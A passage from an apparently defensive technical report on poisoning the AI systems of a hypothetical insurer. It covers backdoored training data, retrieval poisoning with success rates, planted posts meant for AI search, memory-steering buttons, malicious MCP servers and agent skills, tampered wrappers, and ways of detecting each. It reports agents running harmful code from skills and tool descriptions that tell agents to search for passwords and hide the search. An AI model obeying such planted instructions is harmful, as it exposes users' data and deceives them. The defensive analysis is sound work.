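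Logs become stronger evidence if the vendor saves regular checkpoints and gives the insurer hashes of each checkpoint, the code and the data. An auditor can then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. Suppose the vendor divides training into 100 parts and the auditor repeats 10. If the vendor added poison in 20 of the parts, the auditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one. If the vendor put all the poison in one part, the chance is only 10%. With 40,000 examples, each part would hold 400, which leaves room for the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that some backdoors need.

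The vendor could produce a cryptographic proof that it had followed the agreed program on the agreed inputs throughout the training run, and the insurer could check this proof much faster than it could repeat the training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a vendor can plant the backdoors they describe, which inspection cannot detect, by manipulating those numbers alone. The buyer could supply the numbers, the vendor could prove that it had drawn them properly, or several independent servers could generate them together. In all three cases, producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

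An alternative is to use a processor that can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the code and data it loaded. This adds much less computing than a cryptographic proof, but the insurer has to trust the processor's maker and the security of its design. The insurer also can't tell from the signed statement whether the code and data were safe to use.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues hoped that proofs of training would mature enough for buyers to use them easily. In November 2026, Syros and colleagues wrote that there was still no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoor. Microsoft's guidance from the same month, as Pogorelec describes it, relies on comparing weights with the original model and limiting what an agent is allowed to do.

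Goldwasser and colleagues consider another problem more serious than the cost, and better technology wouldn't solve it. A proof of training works when the buyer specifies the job and the vendor only supplies computing power. But the insurer hired its vendor because it didn't know which base model, extra data and settings to use. If the vendor writes the training recipe, a proof that it followed the recipe doesn't show that it wrote the recipe honestly, and the insurer would need another expert to check it.

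## Documents and data feeds that a model retrieves when it answers

A model trained on clean data by an honest vendor can still give a wrong answer if it reads a poisoned document. Outsiders write many of the documents that the insurer's assistant retrieves for each claim.

### How a passage reaches the answer

The system prepares its documents in advance. It cuts each one into passages, often a few hundred characters long, and an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a handler asks a question, the system turns that into a vector as well and scores each passage by how close it is. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

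$$s(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $c$ is the passage's. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The system gives the model the question and the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Many systems first use a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each high-scoring passage and reorders the passages by how well they answer it.

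A poisoned passage therefore has to rank among the top $k$ passages retrieved and change the answer once the model reads it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

### A false price in a licensed feed

Suppose the insurer licenses a feed of repair prices, loads it into the document store and sets $k$ to 3. Someone with access to the feed has added a false entry. A garage then sends a €1,150 invoice for a new front bumper on a common hatchback. The scores in this example are invented.

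| Rank | Passage | Source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front bumper, this model, with sensor recalibration required since June: €1,150 (false) | Price feed | 0.91 |
| 2 | Front bumper, this model: €640 | Price feed | 0.86 |
| 3 | Investigate invoices more than 20% above the usual price | Insurer's handbook | 0.78 |
| 4 | Front bumper, another model: €590 | Price feed | 0.74 |

The false entry makes the invoice match what looks like the latest price, so the assistant may recommend paying. Without it, the invoice would be 80% above the only price for this car, €640, and the assistant would recommend an investigation.

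The model would not have received the false entry if it had scored 0.70. If the entry had ranked first but given no reason for the higher price, the model might have flagged the conflict between the two prices. Someone who could add several entries might fill all three places, pushing out both the correct price and the insurer's own rule.

Some systems look up a price by part number instead of ranking records. If an attacker has altered the record for that part, the assistant always retrieves it, so the attacker only has to make the price believable.

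### PoisonedRAG and its successors

The "RAG" in PoisonedRAG, a paper by Zou and colleagues, stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for having a model retrieve documents when it answers. The researchers used three public stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. For each store, they picked 100 questions, chose a wrong answer to each and planted five short texts per question. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not read the store or query any part of the system. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system in this version gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively.

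Weaker attacks on the smallest store showed why both conditions matter. Planted texts that just repeated the question filled the top five places but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Texts that supported the wrong answer but were not adapted to the question took about half of those places and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

The test favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually read only planted passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one planted text per question and reports that its attack, CorruptRAG, still outperformed earlier ones.

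Those early tests also left out two steps that real systems commonly include, splitting documents into passages and reranking the passages. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. Splitting can separate the part of a planted document that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer, and the reranker then lowers the rank of passages that don't answer the question by themselves. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4o on one public set of questions.

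| Attack | Similarity ranking only | With cutting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| Nie and colleagues' adapted attack | 93% | 92% |

The adapted attack consists of passages that each make sense alone, wherever the system cuts the document. With 128-character passages, it succeeded in about 80% to 86% of tests, or 70% to 77% if the system embedded the whole document before cutting it. With 512-character passages, it succeeded in around 90% of tests either way. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (November 2026) also found that reranking alone doesn't stop stronger attacks.

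In their main setting, Nie and colleagues gave the attacker an open model of the same type as the victim's reranker. GPT-4o answered only 45% of the general-knowledge questions correctly even without an attack, so a well-built system might be harder to mislead. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The experiment with a planted policy rule, described earlier, is closer to an insurer's situation. But that rule made up 1.6% of the store, which implies that the store held only about 60 entries, while a real insurer's would hold many thousands.

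### Who can write to the store

| Source | Who can write to it | Whose answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed feeds | The licensor's staff; businesses that report prices to the licensor | Every handler's |
| Crawled web pages | The site's owner; anyone who can post there | Every handler's |
| Supplier portals | Garages, assessors and others with a login | Every handler's, unless the insurer keeps each supplier's files apart |
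| Customers' uploads | Claimants; anyone whose papers they forward | One claim's, if the insurer keeps claim files apart |
| Staff wikis | Employees, contractors, anyone with a stolen login | Every handler's |
| An assistant's saved memory | The user; authors of links and documents that the user opens | One user's, in all later conversations |

Crawled pages include more user-written text than a buyer might expect. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined three systems that research a subject on the web and write a report. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs they retrieved were on platforms where users supply the content, and Reddit accounted for more than half of those.

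### Posts written for AI search

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this route on commercial products by writing about a harmless, made-up concept on sites that AI-search services often cite. Within seven days, 8 of 10 services, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, had cited the posts. After a service first cited them, 63% of its answers cited them and 32% repeated an invented detail. For an already widely discussed opinion topic, the figures were 19% and 3.5%.

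The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. On five niche subjects, a single post on a frequently cited site always got a response before a matching post elsewhere did. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week.

Liu and colleagues also paid $14 to a company that sells "generative engine optimisation", which aims to get clients into AI answers. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts about a fictitious imaging technique on five sites. Within another hour, ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

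Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists. They published one page on each of 56 such subjects and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a citation. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited it included a warning. Wording the question sceptically made little difference.

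A small garage or a new repair method may have as little coverage online as these inventions. If the insurer's assistant searches the web for either, one planted page could be most of what it finds.

### Companies and activists

Microsoft (2026) found real companies trying to influence assistants through the assistants' saved memory. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, including some in finance, health and legal services. Free software made the buttons easy to add.

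If the assistant saved the request, it could favour that company weeks later in an unrelated conversation. Microsoft didn't measure how often this happened. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported.

Some people plant false text to damage AI systems rather than to promote something. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to do this. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is a single reported success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts work.

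### Russian state claims

Meduza (2025) reported that in March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard accused the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, of publishing false claims so that chatbots would retrieve them. According to Riddle Russia, ten chatbots repeated the network's claims in 34% of NewsGuard's tests, refused to answer in 18% and debunked them in 48%. Later that year, researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern found open propaganda in only 5% of answers from four models.

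The 2026 results differ just as widely. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a July study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of answers respectively.

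Of Claude's answers that repeated a claim, 28% presented it as true, compared with 48% of Mistral's. Those answers made up about 20% of all Claude's answers on these claims and about 34% of Mistral's.

GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, which probably explains much of the gap between its results and the lower ones. But in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, a larger, automated audit, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, even when asked about claims the Kremlin is promoting. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits asked too few questions to support their conclusions.

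These audits also can't separate the effect of a planted page from that of everything else online that makes the same claim. The experiments with invented subjects avoid this problem because nobody had written about those subjects before.

### Controls on what enters the store

The simplest control is usually to limit who can change the shared store. If the insurer keeps each claimant's and garage's uploads in the relevant claim file, a doctored invoice can't affect any other claim. The insurer can also hold back a feed's update until an employee approves any price that differs from the previous one by more than, say, 25%. This would stop the jump from €640 to €1,150, but three successive rises of 22% would reach the same level without needing approval. Approval also takes staff time, and some prices stay out of date until it is given.

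An allow-list restricts retrieval to sources that the insurer has chosen. On the web, a list of approved domains may protect less than it seems to. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, eight of the ten sites each AI-search service cited most let ordinary users publish. GDI tested a block-list by barring Claude from 191 sites. The number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim was similar with the list (10) and without it (13), perhaps because other sites carried the claim too. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Neither kind of list helps when the poisoned data comes from a supplier the insurer has approved, and a strict allow-list also shuts out useful information about new parts and garages.

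### Agreement between sources

Nie and colleagues tested four published defences against their adapted attack. Most of these defences look for conflicts between passages, or between a passage and what the model learned in training. For GPT-4o on the same questions, the four defences reduced the attack success rate from 92% to between 69% and 84%. What a model learned in training would probably help even less in checking this month's price for a bumper.

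Passages can agree because one person wrote them all. The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought appeared on five sites but came from one seller. The insurer therefore has to count independent suppliers instead of passages. If it licensed three price feeds and used the middle price, an attacker who controlled one feed could not move the result outside the range of the other two. With prices of €640, €660 and €1,150, the assistant would use €660. The insurer would have to pay for two more licences, and the protection would fail if all three feeds bought their data from the same collector.

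### Citations and logs

Citations let a handler check an answer against its source, but at 1,000 claims a day and two minutes per check, the insurer would need about 33 hours of work each day. Checking the cited page would also miss the false bumper price, because the feed contains that price.

Some sources that a model retrieves never appear in its citations. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's reviewers had to infer the sources from the text of the answers. An answer can also cite a source without repeating its claims. Three of the services that Liu and colleagues tested cited the researchers' posts about an invented product. From the first citation onward, 36% of those services' answers cited the posts, but fewer than 5% repeated the posts' distinctive claims.

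A log is better evidence for the insurer if it records which passages the model received, the version of each passage, and the model's answer. Such a log still doesn't identify which passage changed the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) compares methods for tracing a wrong answer to its source, including one that tries to find the exact characters responsible. Another approach scores each passage by its similarity to the question, its relation to the answer and its influence on what a second model writes.

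The insurer can run a simpler test by removing one passage at a time and asking the question again. With three passages, that means three versions of the test, and each needs several runs because the answers may vary by chance. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, the replies ranged from stating the claim as fact to saying there was no evidence for it. The logs also contain claimants' personal details, so the insurer has to protect the logs and decide how long to keep them.

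### Deletion and recovery

Suppose the false bumper price enters the store in June and the insurer discovers it in September. The insurer can delete the entry without retraining the model, but it also has to get the licensor to correct the feed, or the next update may restore it.

Copies of a web page can survive after the original is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their posts after 11 days, but Doubao and several other services still cited them over the next four days, probably from cached pages or an index that had not yet updated. Deleting a page also doesn't delete what an assistant has saved about it in memory, so that has to be cleared separately. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and remove any they don't recognise. A company with hundreds of users would have to arrange this for all of them.

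The answers from June to September are harder to correct. If the insurer finds from its logs that 300 assessments used the false price, it can rerun those claims without it and review any where the recommendation changes. It may not get back money it has already paid. If a handler copied one of the answers into the staff wiki, the false price is now in a second document, where it looks like independent confirmation.

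Deletion is not enough if the insurer or its vendor has already fine-tuned the next model on those assessments. The insurer would then have to retrain the model without the affected assessments, and it would need logs to identify them.

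## Third-party plug-ins and the files that surround a model

A poisoned document can mislead the insurer's assistant, but a plug-in can also take actions, such as looking up a car, sending an email or paying a garage. Outside authors write most plug-ins, and their code often runs on the buyer's own computers.

### How a model uses a plug-in

Suppose the insurer connects a vehicle-registration lookup plug-in to its assistant. The client, the program that runs the assistant, requests a list of the plug-in's tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool needs. The client gives these entries to the model along with the handler's question, and the model has no other information about the lookup.

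When a claim mentions a car, the model may select the lookup as relevant to the task and generate a short request containing the tool's name and the registration number. The client passes the request to the plug-in, whose code runs and returns text, such as the car's make, model and year. The client adds this text to the conversation, and the model processes it before generating the next step.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these exchanges, and a plug-in that follows it is called an MCP server. According to SC Media, these servers connect AI tools to services such as email, databases and software development environments. An MCP server can run on the insurer's own computer, or the supplier can run it elsewhere and provide access over the internet, in which case the insurer never has a copy of the code.

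An agent skill is a package of written instructions for a type of task, often with example code, settings and scripts. According to Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, a coding agent searches for skills whose descriptions match its task, loads the best matches into the model's context and follows them. Nothing verifies a skill's content when the agent loads it. One public marketplace listed more than 630,000 skills and required no security review.

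### Four places where an outside author can change behaviour

The description influences the model before the model calls any tool. If the lookup's description lists the claimant's bank details as needed "for verification", the model may include them in its request. A description can also affect how the model uses other tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs built a harmless-looking tool that later changed its description. The new description led an agent to send a user's chat history to an attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp plug-in.

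The text a plug-in returns works like a retrieved document. A vehicle lookup, for example, might return the wrong model year or add a claim that an engineer has already inspected the car.

The plug-in's code can do harm without misleading the model. For example, it could look up the car correctly and also copy the claim to another company. A skill's scripts usually run with whatever access the agent has. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so installing a malicious one gives the attacker complete control of the agent's identity.

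An update can change the description, the returned text or the code after the insurer has approved them. The supplier of a remote server can make these changes without the insurer installing anything.

### When a plug-in attack becomes training-data poisoning

Most plug-in attacks change what the model reads or what the computer runs, without changing the model's weights. A false description or result counts as data poisoning if the term includes material a model reads when it answers. Code that secretly copies emails isn't data poisoning, because it doesn't change anything the model reads or learns from. In both cases, removing the plug-in stops the behaviour but doesn't recover stolen data or reverse a payment.

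Plug-in attacks become training-data poisoning when somebody trains a model on logs of plug-in use. At 1,000 claims a day, a lookup that misled the assistant on one claim in ten would leave 100 bad traces in the logs every day. In the simulated shop, 100 poisoned traces were enough to plant a backdoor, although the researchers had designed those traces to teach one specific action. Environment poisoning of agent traces deliberately uses the same route. Uninstalling the lookup wouldn't remove what the model had learned from the bad traces, and the insurer could exclude them from retraining only if the logs recorded which plug-in was active and its version.

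### How often agents follow a malicious skill

In a study published in April 2026, Qu and colleagues made 1,070 malicious skills and tried each one on eight combinations of model and coding agent. Depending on the combination, the agent produced harmful code or settings in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests, and also ran them in 2.3% to 27.1% of tests. These figures are probably too low for two of the combinations, where more than 60% of runs ended in technical errors that counted as failed attacks.

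How often the model ran the harmful code depended heavily on the software around it. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, ran the code in 2.4% of tests inside Claude Code, which adds its own security checks, and in 27.1% inside OpenHands, which the researchers describe as relying on the model's own safeguards. A buyer therefore can't take a model's record in one agent as evidence of how safe it will be in another.

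Scanning the skill files without running them caught 90.7% of the malicious skills. About 27 of the 1,070 (2.5%) got past both the scanner and the models' safeguards, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. The tests started with the skill already loaded, so they didn't measure how often an agent would pick it from a marketplace. The researchers reported their findings to the agents' makers, who confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

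### Prompt templates and settings files

Besides its plug-ins and model weights, the insurer's assistant depends on several other files. A prompt template holds the fixed text into which the system inserts each claim. A settings file controls details such as the length and format of answers. A small program called a wrapper reads both, sends the prompt to the model and tidies the answer before the handler sees it. Vendors often copy these files from public repositories.

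*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) tested whether somebody could change an assistant's output through these files alone. The researchers built fifteen deployments, using both open models and commercial models reached over the internet, and didn't change any model's weights, training data or instructions. The attack used a wrapper and a settings file that each looked harmless. When the two matched, the wrapper altered the answer after the model had written it.

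The altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on the five deployments in the main test. The table shows how often it still appeared under each defence.

| Defence | Range across the five deployments |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Inspecting the settings file | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| Filtering suspicious prompts and answers | 68–76% |
| Signing the model but not the surrounding files | 75–82% |

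A signature lets the buyer detect any change to a signed file. Signing only the model doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack never changes the model. Arif and colleagues report that the hidden check worked every time, and they attribute the fall from 91–100% to 75–82% to the way each task displayed, extracted or filtered the answer. Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and the settings file, blocked the attack.

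An accuracy test would probably have missed the change. On six sets of classification, reasoning and image questions, accuracy moved by less than two percentage points, and in one case it rose. The change added less than 0.5% to processing time.

For ethical reasons, the researchers tested only harmless changes. Adding a banner or a disclaimer nearly always worked. Reordering a list of recommendations worked in only 17% of cases, largely because many answers contained no list. Code that can add a sentence could presumably also change "investigate" to "pay", but the study didn't test this. The attack also needs someone to supply a secret key when the system runs. A vendor who installs the assistant could do this easily, but a stranger who only publishes the files would have to find a way to get the key into the insurer's system.

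A matching hash on the weights therefore proves to the insurer that it has the right model, but not that the handler sees what the model wrote. Buying access to a leading developer's model doesn't help either, because the wrapper sits between that model and the handler. The attack succeeded in 94% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Arif and colleagues propose software that compares the wrapper with a trusted copy each time it runs, but this works only if such a copy exists.

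### Plug-ins that were malicious from the start

Unlike the attacks in those two studies, malicious plug-ins have reached real users. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of them presented a program that steals data from Apple computers as a prerequisite for users to install. By 16 February, Koi (2026) had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

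These counts don't show how many people were affected. Snyk (2026), another security company, reports that one skill had 7,743 downloads when a Snyk researcher identified it on 2 February. It was gone from the marketplace a day later, but the attacker put it back under a slightly different name the same day. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, described further cases in November. In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported on servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and whose malware started before the agent had made any tool calls.

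### Plug-ins that changed after people adopted them

The best-documented case is postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email that appeared in September 2025 on npm, a public registry of software packages. Postmark, the email company whose name it used, says it had nothing to do with the package. Fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's author controlled. When an assistant used the tool to send an email, the tool still reported success. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* classifies this as a backdoor in code, with no manipulation of prompts.

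Koi found the change because its monitoring software flagged new behaviour in that version. Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before becoming malicious, but by Snyk's timeline this one was clean for only about two days. The author published the first version on 15 September and the malicious one by 17 September. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, after about eight days as malware.

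The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated about 300 affected organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643. One organisation can account for many downloads, so 300 could be far too high. Deleting the package from npm didn't end the theft, because installed copies keep running until somebody removes them.

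A larger case came to light in August 2026. Attackers had copied real skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel, and published them under similar names. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the copies were harmless until they had gained installations, when the attackers added instructions to hunt for passwords and access keys. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how its researchers found the copies on 1 August while testing skills for a conference talk. Archived pages show them trending on 11 July, three weeks earlier. The registry displayed more than 1.7 million installations for the copies combined, a figure that counts downloads rather than victims.

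An attacker can also tamper with an honest supplier's product on its way to the buyer, as happened with LiteLLM. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, delivered an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The altered extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to enable remote login. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) quotes Cursor's estimate that at most 5,000 users were affected. The security project OpenSourceMalware disclosed the problem, and investigators traced it to a break-in at Cursor's marketplace.

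Fogel's *Deadbugz* report describes an attack that got less far. On 10 August 2026, one account proposed 23 changes to unrelated software projects within 74 minutes, most of them to connect a remote MCP server that formatted and summarised text. After three ordinary uses, the server replaced its tool descriptions with instructions to search for passwords and hide the search from the user. A brief trial of a plug-in is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. When the security company Pillar reviewed the proposals, none of the projects had accepted one through the normal process.

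### What each control covers

| Control | Description | Returned text | Code | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | No | No | No | Yes, for installed files |
| Review on update | Yes, if it changes | No | Yes, if the buyer has the code | Yes, for changes the buyer can see |
| Least privilege | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Can stop data leaving | Can stop data leaving | Can stop data leaving | Can stop data leaving |
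| Human approval | Yes, for visible actions | Yes, for visible actions | No | Only if it leads to a visible action |
| Private registry | Yes, for reviewed files | No | Yes, for reviewed files | Yes, for installed files |

If the insurer fixes the version, it keeps running the copy it approved until it chooses to change. This would have protected anyone already using a clean version of postmark-mcp, as well as Claude Code users who had turned off automatic updates in Cursor. The drawback is that old software keeps its old faults. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data and have serious flaws nobody is patching. Fixing the version also doesn't protect against changes on a remote server, where the supplier decides what runs.

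Reviewing an update means comparing the new version with the approved one. For postmark-mcp, the comparison would have shown one suspicious line. For remote servers, Fogel recommends that the client store a fingerprint of the tool descriptions at approval and ask for approval again if they change. This would have caught the server that changed after three uses. The insurer would still have to test the assistant after harmless updates, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, AI systems contain undeclared dependencies that no version-management tool tracks, such as the one between a prompt and the answer format that another program expects.

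A review can also miss instructions that the plug-in fetches later. In a June 2026 demonstration, the security company AIR published a harmless skill that linked to outside content. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, independently traced what he could and explains that AIR changed the linked content after the review. The skill file stayed the same, so neither keeping to one version nor reviewing updates would have revealed the change. A stricter rule would reject any skill that takes instructions from an outside address, or require a reviewed copy of the linked content inside the skill.

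Least privilege means giving each plug-in only the access its task requires. The registration lookup needs a number plate, but not the claimant's name or access to the payment system. In Cursor's incident, limited access reduced the harm. The extension needed administrator rights to open a computer to remote login, and it lacked them on most Apple and Windows machines, so the attacker could not have logged in to those. It still sent out details of the machine. Least privilege also wouldn't have helped much with postmark-mcp, since an email tool has to be able to send email.

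Limits on outgoing traffic, which let the assistant's computers contact only approved addresses, would block a plug-in that sends passwords straight to an attacker's server. Snyk advised users of postmark-mcp to block the attacker's domain, but the published code suggests that this alone would not have stopped the copying. The blind copy was part of an ordinary request to Postmark, whose servers delivered it, so the only traffic crossing the insurer's firewall would have gone to an approved service. A rule in the email account restricting who may receive messages would have worked better.

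Human approval is most useful for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders. If a false description or result leads the model to propose a payment, a handler can refuse it. But the handler sees only the model's request. With postmark-mcp, the handler would have approved the right message to the right person, and the code would have added the extra recipient afterwards. Requiring approval too often also makes it meaningless. At 1,000 claims a day and four tool calls per claim, ten seconds per approval would take about 11 hours of work a day, so the insurer should exempt routine lookups.

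A private registry is the insurer's own store of reviewed plug-ins, and staff can install only from there. It keeps out look-alikes and would have excluded the ClawHub skill that returned under a new name, which a list of banned names would have missed. Its protection depends on the quality of the review. Before admitting postmark-mcp, for example, a reviewer could have asked Postmark whether the package was its own, and Postmark had not published an MCP server on npm. Companies such as Koi sell software that does this screening, so they have a commercial interest in recommending it. The registry should also hold templates, wrappers and settings files, the kinds of file that Arif and colleagues tampered with.

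The text a plug-in returns is the hardest to control because it is supposed to differ with every call, so there is no approved version to compare it with. The insurer can make the client accept only certain fields from the lookup, such as make, model and year. This would remove an added sentence about an inspection, but the insurer would need an independent source to catch a false model year.

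## Testing delivered data and models

Before using a delivery, the insurer can read a sample of the examples, run statistics over all of them, question the finished model and, if it has the weights, scan them. Each check in this acceptance test finds some kinds of poison and misses others. The insurer can calculate in advance how much the simplest check, reading a sample, is likely to miss.

### How many examples to read

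Suppose a dataset has 100,000 items, 250 of them poisoned. A reviewer reads a random fraction $f$ of the items and recognises a poisoned one with probability $r$. The reviewer therefore catches any given poisoned item with probability $fr$. With $k$ poisoned items, and assuming that each catch or miss is independent of the others, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-fr)^k$$

If a dataset contains 250 poisoned items, a reviewer who recognises every poisoned item needs to read a random 1.2% of the dataset to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since $1-(1-0.012)^{250} \approx 0.95$. A reviewer who recognises only one in twenty has to read 24%, because 0.24 × 0.05 is also 0.012.

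| Chance of recognising a poisoned item | Items to read for a 95% chance of catching one | Poisoned items left after reading all 100,000 and deleting the finds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 0 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 125 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 200 |
| 5% | 24,000 | about 238 |
| 1% | Out of reach (92% after reading everything) | about 248 |

Catching one poisoned item is much easier than catching them all. A reviewer who reads the whole dataset and recognises 5% of the poisoned items will almost certainly find at least one, but only about 12 of the 250. Deleting those 12 leaves far more than the 50 to 90 examples that switched GPT-3.5-turbo's language in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the reviewer reads only 24% of the items, they will find about one in every 83 poisoned items on average (0.24 × 0.05 = 0.012). The insurer should therefore reject the whole delivery after one confirmed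 find.

Checking flagged examples can take more work than finding them, because reviewers also flag harmless ones. If a reviewer did no better than the language-model judges in *Phantom Transfer*, and flagged 5% of both poisoned and clean examples, they would flag about 1,200 in a sample of 24,000, and only about three of those would be poisoned. To identify those three, the insurer would have to compare each flagged example with the original claim file, if the supplier still has it, or ask a second handler to assess the claim without seeing the first answer.

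The independence assumption also overstates the buyer's chance of detecting poisoned examples. A poisoner usually repeats one trick, so a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it every time. Suppose recognition is 5% because only one handler in twenty knows that the garage inflates its invoices. A single randomly chosen reviewer then has at most a 5% chance of catching anything, however many examples they read. With ten randomly chosen reviewers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one knows about the garage, so adding reviewers with different knowledge helps more than giving one reviewer a larger sample.

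Suppose 80 of the insurer's 40,000 examples are poisoned. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to read about 1,470 examples if they recognise every poisoned example they read, or about 29,400 if they recognise only 5% of them. At two minutes per example, that would take 49 hours in the first case and 980 hours in the second.

### Screening every example

Software can check the whole dataset. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, start by training a model on the suspect data and recording its activations, the numbers inside the network, as it processes each example. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that such methods need the poisoned training set. The insurer can use them on data it has bought, but not on a finished model whose vendor doesn't share the final mix of training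 data.

Activation clustering divides all the examples with the same label into two groups according to the model's activations. In most examples that recommend payment, the model may respond to a low price or clear photographs, but in the poisoned ones it may respond to the garage's name. If the poisoned examples form a small group of their own, a handler can read that group instead of a random sample.

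Spectral signatures find the direction in which the activations vary most and score each example by how far it lies from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ holds the activations for example $i$, $\bar h$ is their average and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. The buyer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works when poison is the main source of unusual variation. With 80 poisoned examples in 40,000, $v$ could easily separate motor claims from home claims instead.

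Both methods assume that poisoned examples are an unusual minority. Honest examples, such as claims from a single hailstorm, can be unusual too. If a compromised model wrote the whole delivery, there is no clean majority to compare the poison against. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* defeated clustering, among other defences.

With a trusted reference set, testing doesn't depend on most of the delivered data being clean. The insurer could compare the delivered examples with assessments by its own experienced handlers. Suppose those handlers pay 20% of large repair invoices without an inspection, but 60 of the 100 delivered examples about one garage recommend doing so. At the handlers' rate, the expected number would be 20, with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 is 10 standard deviations above that.

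The insurer doesn't know which garage to check, though. If it tests 2,000 garages, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 20 false alarms. The trigger might instead be a phrase, a date or a type of car, and checking for each of these adds more alarms. Some of the differences it finds will be real but innocent, such as when a supplier's claims come from a region where repairs cost more.

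### Discovering a trait that no example shows

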